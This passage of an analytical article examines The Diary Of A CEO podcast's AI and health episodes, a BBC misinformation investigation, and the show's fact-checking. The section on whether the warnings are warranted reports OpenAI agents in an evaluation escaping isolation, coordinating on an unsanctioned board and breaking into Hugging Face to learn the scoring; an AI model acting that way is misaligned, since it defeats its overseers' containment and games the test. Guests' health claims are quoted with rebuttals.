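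Zitron also said that "all of these companies run at a horrifying loss", with OpenAI as his main example. This was too sweeping for Anthropic, which made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Zitron spoke in August, before the securities filing with these figures came out, and Anthropic's return to a loss gives his claim some support. He gave no date for his larger forecast, an AI crash that could wipe out the economy, so it can't be shown wrong by any particular time.

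Zitron's record gives listeners a reason for caution. Luu went through a list of his past predictions, dropped those that could not be tested and found the rest generally wrong. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% both that year and the next. He also thought Google's target of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that someone should lose their job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million users.

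Luu used ChatGPT to compile the list, writes about Zitron with open contempt and expects his own post to contain errors. He was also not reviewing the Bartlett interview. But the financial results are public, and they count against Zitron regardless of Luu's opinion of him. The Diary Of A CEO's notes introduce Zitron as "one of the most cited voices" on the AI bubble, which is a claim about how often people quote him rather than how often he has been right.

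### The case that the warnings are warranted

Bartlett's defenders can point out that the most frightening idea in these episodes, that people could lose control of AI, comes from scientists as eminent as Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Hinton also described the disagreement fairly. He said his friend Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, expects people to stay in control, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is sure that AI would kill everyone. Hinton thought both positions were extreme, and added that anyone who claims to know exactly what will happen is "talking nonsense".

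Events have since made some of the warnings more plausible. Gawdat's June 2026 interview had a chapter called "Could AI Decide to Leave the Server?" The following month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

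The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. They weren't trying to harm people, so the incident is poor evidence of an extinction risk. It is good evidence, though, that AI agents can get around their limits and work together in ways their developers did not intend. Many people would have dismissed that as science fiction when Bartlett first interviewed Gawdat.

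This defence is much stronger for the warnings about danger than for the predicted dates. Hinton also expects AI to replace people in routine intellectual work, but he didn't say by what year. He guessed that superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at almost everything, was 10 to 20 years away and said it might take 50. Nothing he told Bartlett supports a forecast that 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027.

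## The BBC's health investigation and the show's fact-checking

In December 2024, the BBC World Service examined the show's health episodes claim by claim. Nobody appears to have done the same for the AI interviews. The investigation is still relevant to them because the show's critics continue to cite it and because FlightStory began adding fact-checks to its videos the following year.

### How the BBC counted

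The BBC's journalists reviewed the 23 health-related episodes the show released between April and November 2024. They found potentially harmful claims in 15 and checked those episodes with four specialists: the cancer research professor David Grimes, the NHS diabetes adviser Partha Kar, the surgeon Liz O'Riordan, and Heidi Larson, who studies public confidence in healthcare. The 15 episodes contained an average of 14 harmful claims each, according to the BBC's *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast* (2024).

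The BBC's average of 14 harmful claims per episode covers 15 health episodes, or about 210 claims in total. It leaves out the eight health episodes in which the BBC had seen no potential harm. If those eight had no harmful claims, the average across all 23 was about nine. BusinessCloud, a business news site, didn't make this distinction when it opened its report by saying that guests were making 14 harmful claims "on each episode".

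The BBC counted a claim as harmful if it was advice that could damage the health of someone who followed it. One of the misleading claims it listed, that COVID was an engineered weapon, isn't advice. The BBC published only a few examples, so outsiders can't reproduce the count or see how it handled repeated claims by the same guest.

The BBC also gave no figure for accurate claims. The neurologist Steven Novella, in The NESS's *Podcast Pseudoscience* (2024), compared the findings with a 2014 study of *The Dr Oz Show*, an American television programme. That study found that evidence supported 46% of the show's recommendations and contradicted 15%, with no evidence either way for the rest. There is no such breakdown for Bartlett's guests. If a guest made 30 claims in two hours, 14 bad ones would be about 47% of the total, but if the guest made 200, they would be 7%. The figure of 14 is a rough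 measure, but the BBC's case doesn't depend on it, because some of the individual claims were dangerous.

### Seyfried and Malhotra

Thomas Seyfried, a biology professor at Boston College, appeared in October 2024. He promotes the low-carbohydrate, high-fat ketogenic diet as a cancer treatment. He suggested that radiotherapy and chemotherapy extend patients' lives by only one or two months, and he compared modern treatments to "medieval cures". Bartlett did not react. The BBC responded that cancer survival in the UK has doubled in 50 years and that the American cancer death rate has fallen by 33% since 1990. Those figures are only a partial rebuttal, since less smoking and earlier diagnosis also helped. Grimes objected more directly that patients who restrict their diet during treatment could become very ill and do worse than if they had listened to their oncologists. Seyfried told the BBC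 that he stood by what he had said.

Aseem Malhotra, a cardiologist who opposed COVID vaccines, told Bartlett in July 2024 that the vaccine had been a "net negative for society". The BBC World Service's film *The truth behind the Diary of a CEO podcast* shows Bartlett replying by describing the bizarre symptoms he had with COVID. The World Health Organization estimates that the vaccines saved 14 million lives, according to Novella.

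In another example from the film, the doctor Mark Hyman said that gluten could cause autism, schizophrenia and much else, and Bartlett then asked him what personal experiences had drawn him to health. Another guest, Jessie Inchauspé, known as the Glucose Goddess, said that three women on her programme had got their periods back and become pregnant within a month. "Three is a huge sample," one of the BBC's experts joked. This was slightly unfair, because three was the number of success stories, and Inchauspé said nearly 3,000 people had taken part. A few successes among thousands of people are still weak evidence that the programme worked.

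Film excerpts can make any interviewer look passive, since he may return to a claim later. The BBC addressed this in Seyfried's case by reporting that Bartlett never challenged the diet claim in the episode. This was worse than his August 2025 interview with Gawdat, in which he argued back, and closer to their 2023 interview.

### Investments and regulation

Cécile Simmons, who studies disinformation at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, raised the issue of Bartlett's financial interests. He had invested in Huel, which sells meal replacements, and in Zoe, which sells a nutrition programme that uses blood sugar monitors. The founders of both companies had been guests on the show. The Advertising Standards Authority had also banned two Facebook adverts in which Bartlett promoted the companies' products without disclosing that he was an investor.

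Simmons argued that these stakes gave Bartlett an additional interest in covering health. That is plausible, but the BBC produced no evidence that they had led him to book a guest or soften a question. A simpler motive may have been audience growth, as the channel's monthly YouTube views rose from nine million to 15 million after the show turned towards health.

Bartlett broke no broadcasting rules, because Ofcom, the British media regulator, sets standards of accuracy and impartiality for broadcasters but doesn't regulate podcasts. The News Agents, a British news podcast, concluded that podcasters face no repercussions for sharing health misinformation. An advert for a meal replacement therefore gets more official scrutiny than a guest's claim about chemotherapy. Ofcom doesn't regulate the AI episodes either.

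Regulated broadcasters make similar mistakes, and the BBC admits one of its own in the film. BBC News interviewed Malhotra about heart medication in January 2023, and he used the interview to make misleading claims about COVID vaccines. The BBC apologised and said it should have been better prepared to challenge him. In January 2024 its programme *Dragons' Den* showed Bartlett investing in "Ear Seeds", acupuncture beads that the BBC now says were falsely promoted as a cure for the chronic illness ME. The BBC added a disclaimer after viewers complained.

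### The replies, tested

Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, called the investigation "disappointing, misleading and frankly, disingenuous". It objected that the BBC had reviewed 15 of nearly 400 episodes, less than 4%, and an "extremely limited proportion of guests".

The percentage is right, but the 400 episodes go back to 2017, and the BBC was investigating a recent change. Nearly half of the episodes in the six months before the film featured guests who focused on health. If that share held for the slightly longer period of the investigation, the 15 episodes were close to a third of all the episodes released in that time. Flight Studio's objection works better as a warning against applying the results to other subjects, since the BBC's figures don't show how many false claims the AI interviews contain.

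The company also said that it researched every guest thoroughly and offered guests "freedom of expression". Novella thought this the laziest possible defence. Steph Bridgeman, who runs a media analysis firm, disagreed with the BBC's critics of the show, telling BusinessCloud's readers that podcasts had aired truths that would not otherwise have been heard. But Bartlett could have asked Seyfried where the figure of one or two months came from without limiting his freedom of expression.

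The show's team was once more candid about its approach. In *The Diary Of A CEO team writes a new chapter with subscriptions*, an undated Apple Podcasts interview from when it had just over ten members, the team promised guests a space without "editorial oversight" and left the audience to form its own opinion. The team also named Gawdat as Bartlett's favourite guest of all time, before the AI interviews took place. This preference may help explain why Bartlett has invited him back so often.

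At the end of the Malhotra episode, Bartlett explained that he wanted to "present some of the other side" because "the truth is usually somewhere in the middle". He added that people had once reacted with horror to the ideas of the suffragettes, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. But those ideas were mainly moral and political, whereas the number of lives a vaccine saved is a matter of evidence, and the true figure doesn't change because somebody gives a more extreme answer.

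This defence is stronger for AI, since even Hinton and LeCun disagree about how dangerous it is. But the show would still need to tell listeners which claims specialists disagree about and which are one guest's guess.

### A changing account of the checks

The show announced its fact-checking on Bartlett's website on 24 November 2025. A medical PhD graduate was reviewing each health-focused episode and writing on-screen notes, according to the show's *Steven Bartlett's Diary of a CEO Becomes First Major Podcast* (2025). The work had started more than six months earlier. BusinessCloud noted that the announcement was discreet and did not mention the BBC.

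The November announcement described checks on health episodes only. By 28 July 2026, The Diary Of A CEO (2026) had announced that an independent medical PhD had checked "every single episode" before publication since early 2025, which would include the interviews with Hinton, Yampolskiy and Bengio.

In October, Bartlett gave a third version of how the show checked its facts. Asked about the BBC's findings, he told *Fortune* that his team had contracted a full-time medical PhD for the health episodes, as Sataua reported, and that an independent review team now checked all of them. Ten days later, Lucia Moses of Business Insider reported that the team also ran every episode through an AI-assisted review. The review used the AI models Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google, along with Consensus, a search engine for academic research. The executive producer, Hans Sahni, told Moses that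 the show had checked 71 episodes with the PhD researcher.

By late November, the show's website had an account of its fact-checking that roughly matched these reports. According to *How The Diary Of A CEO Fact-Checks Its Episodes On Screen*, the PhD checks some episodes, an outside company checks others, and every new episode also gets the AI-assisted review.

Sahni's figure makes the July claim very hard to believe. The show released 20 full episodes in the 67 days to 26 November 2026. At that rate, it would have released more than 150 between late May 2025 and the end of October 2026, over twice as many as 71. For 71 to be all of them, the show would have had to release only about one a week. Most likely the PhD has mainly checked health episodes all along, and FlightStory later added other checks for the rest. If so, the July announcement was inaccurate.

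The website quotes Business Insider, *Fortune*, Podnews and BusinessCloud to show that others have reported on the process. The quoted passages rely on statements from Bartlett, his staff or his website, so they don't independently confirm that the checks work.

### What reaches the audience

The on-screen notes are called DOAC Community Notes, a name that recalls the notes on the social network X, which users write and rate. The audience has no such role on Bartlett's show, where checkers review the episode and the show's own team decides which notes to display. FlightStory calls the PhD researcher independent, but the producers who make the final decision want the interview to go well.

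The notes appear only on video. In the audio version, the team cuts claims that it judges inaccurate. This protects listeners from some false statements, but it also keeps them from knowing that a guest made those statements, which might have helped them judge the rest of the interview. The 2025 announcement praised the show for adding context "rather than just editing out controversial statements", a phrase missing from the 2026 version.

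Listeners can also read research documents, though not all episode notes have linked to them. In December 2025 the audio notes for an episode with the sleep scientist Matt Walker had no link, although the researcher had compiled 66 pages on sleep, according to *Steven Bartlett Introduces On-Screen Fact Checks to "Diary of a CEO" Podcast*, a trade report. FlightStory told Podnews in September 2026 that it linked the research from "the relevant episode show notes". This seems to be true of recent health episodes, such as an April 2026 interview with a doctor, whose notes in Apple Podcasts' *DOAC EXTRA* include a link.

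Seyfried's earlier appearance had embarrassed the show, and his return on 16 July 2026 tested its new fact-checking system. Podnews' *Cheerful Earful to bring funny back* criticised the audio notes for having no link to the fact-check and reported that the YouTube link was broken. A later copy of the notes has a full link, so FlightStory may have fixed it. The notes to The Diary Of A CEO's *Leading Cancer Researcher* (2026) carry a disclaimer about medical advice and present the diet as a way to make chemotherapy work better, which is a safer message than the one in 2024. But they also ask for donations to Seyfried's research, and the episode's title continues, "They're Ignoring My Research, Cancer Patients Must Know This!" The show's descriptions of its fact-checking cover what guests say and never mention titles or thumbnails. This is a serious omission for the AI episodes, since some of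 their titles are more misleading than the interviews.

### Checking an AI episode

At least one AI episode did get a research document. The Diary Of CEO's *Independent Research & further reading* (2025) covers 35 topics from the May 2025 debate on AI agents, and parts of it are useful. One speaker suggested that YouTube's former chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, quite possibly died of a vaccine injury. The unnamed researcher replied, with seven references, that she had lung cancer and that there is no evidence vaccines cause cancer. Another speaker said that regulation had kept OpenAI's o3 model out of Europe, but the researcher found no official statement confirming it.

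The work on AI is much weaker. While discussing a teenager's suicide, a speaker mentioned large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. In the transcript, "LLMs" became "LMS", which the researcher explained as Learning Management System, software for running courses. Anyone who worked on AI would have noticed the mistake, especially as the quotation above the explanation includes the words "large language models".

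Elsewhere the researcher supplied sources without judging the claims. The document links to a news article for Elon Musk's forecast that AI would surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2029, but doesn't comment on the forecast. It reproduces charts from a February 2018 PwC study on the risk that automation poses to women and to people without degrees, without warning that the study predates ChatGPT by more than four years. It cites only Klarna for the company's statement that its chatbot did the work of 700 people.

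One speaker said that the number of minutes an AI agent can run was doubling every seven months. The researcher quoted the study behind this claim, which instead measured the length of tasks, in human working time, that agents complete with 50% reliability. The document includes both statements but doesn't point out the difference. Two of its web links contain a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT, so the researcher was probably already using AI to find sources.

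The show has published less evidence of fact-checking for its later AI episodes. The show notes for the 2026 interviews with Gawdat and Lennox, as copied by the podcast app Podder, contain no research link, while those for a diabetes interview from the same period do. The notes for the Zitron episode have none either. On the show's Apple page, only the dementia episode had a link among five consecutive episodes from late October to mid-November 2026. The show may have checked the others without publishing the results. Its published examples of Community Notes concern dementia rates, menstrual blood loss and creatine, and none is known for an AI interview.

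Nor does Bartlett appear to have replied publicly to criticism of the AI episodes in particular. His answer to *Fortune* was about health.

A medical PhD is a poor qualification for judging claims about AI. Someone trained in medical research can ask where a statistic came from, and would probably have questioned Gawdat's IQ figure of 1,600. But that training doesn't help them judge whether a model can plan or what an experiment on AI agents showed. The outside company may employ people who can judge such claims, though the show gave no details of their expertise in its November account.

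The AI tools have more information on the subject, but two of them come from companies that the guests discuss. If Zitron says that Anthropic is burning through billions, it would be odd to rely on Claude, Anthropic's own model, to check the claim. A person could check the company's financial filings instead. Consensus is less useful for this because it searches academic papers.

Fact-checkers can't mark a forecast as false before its deadline, but a note could include other forecasters' estimates and the guest's earlier predictions. Viewers could then judge the forecast for themselves, which is what the show says its notes are for. Audio listeners would not get the note. The team cuts statements it finds inaccurate, but a forecast that nobody can yet prove wrong would presumably stay in.
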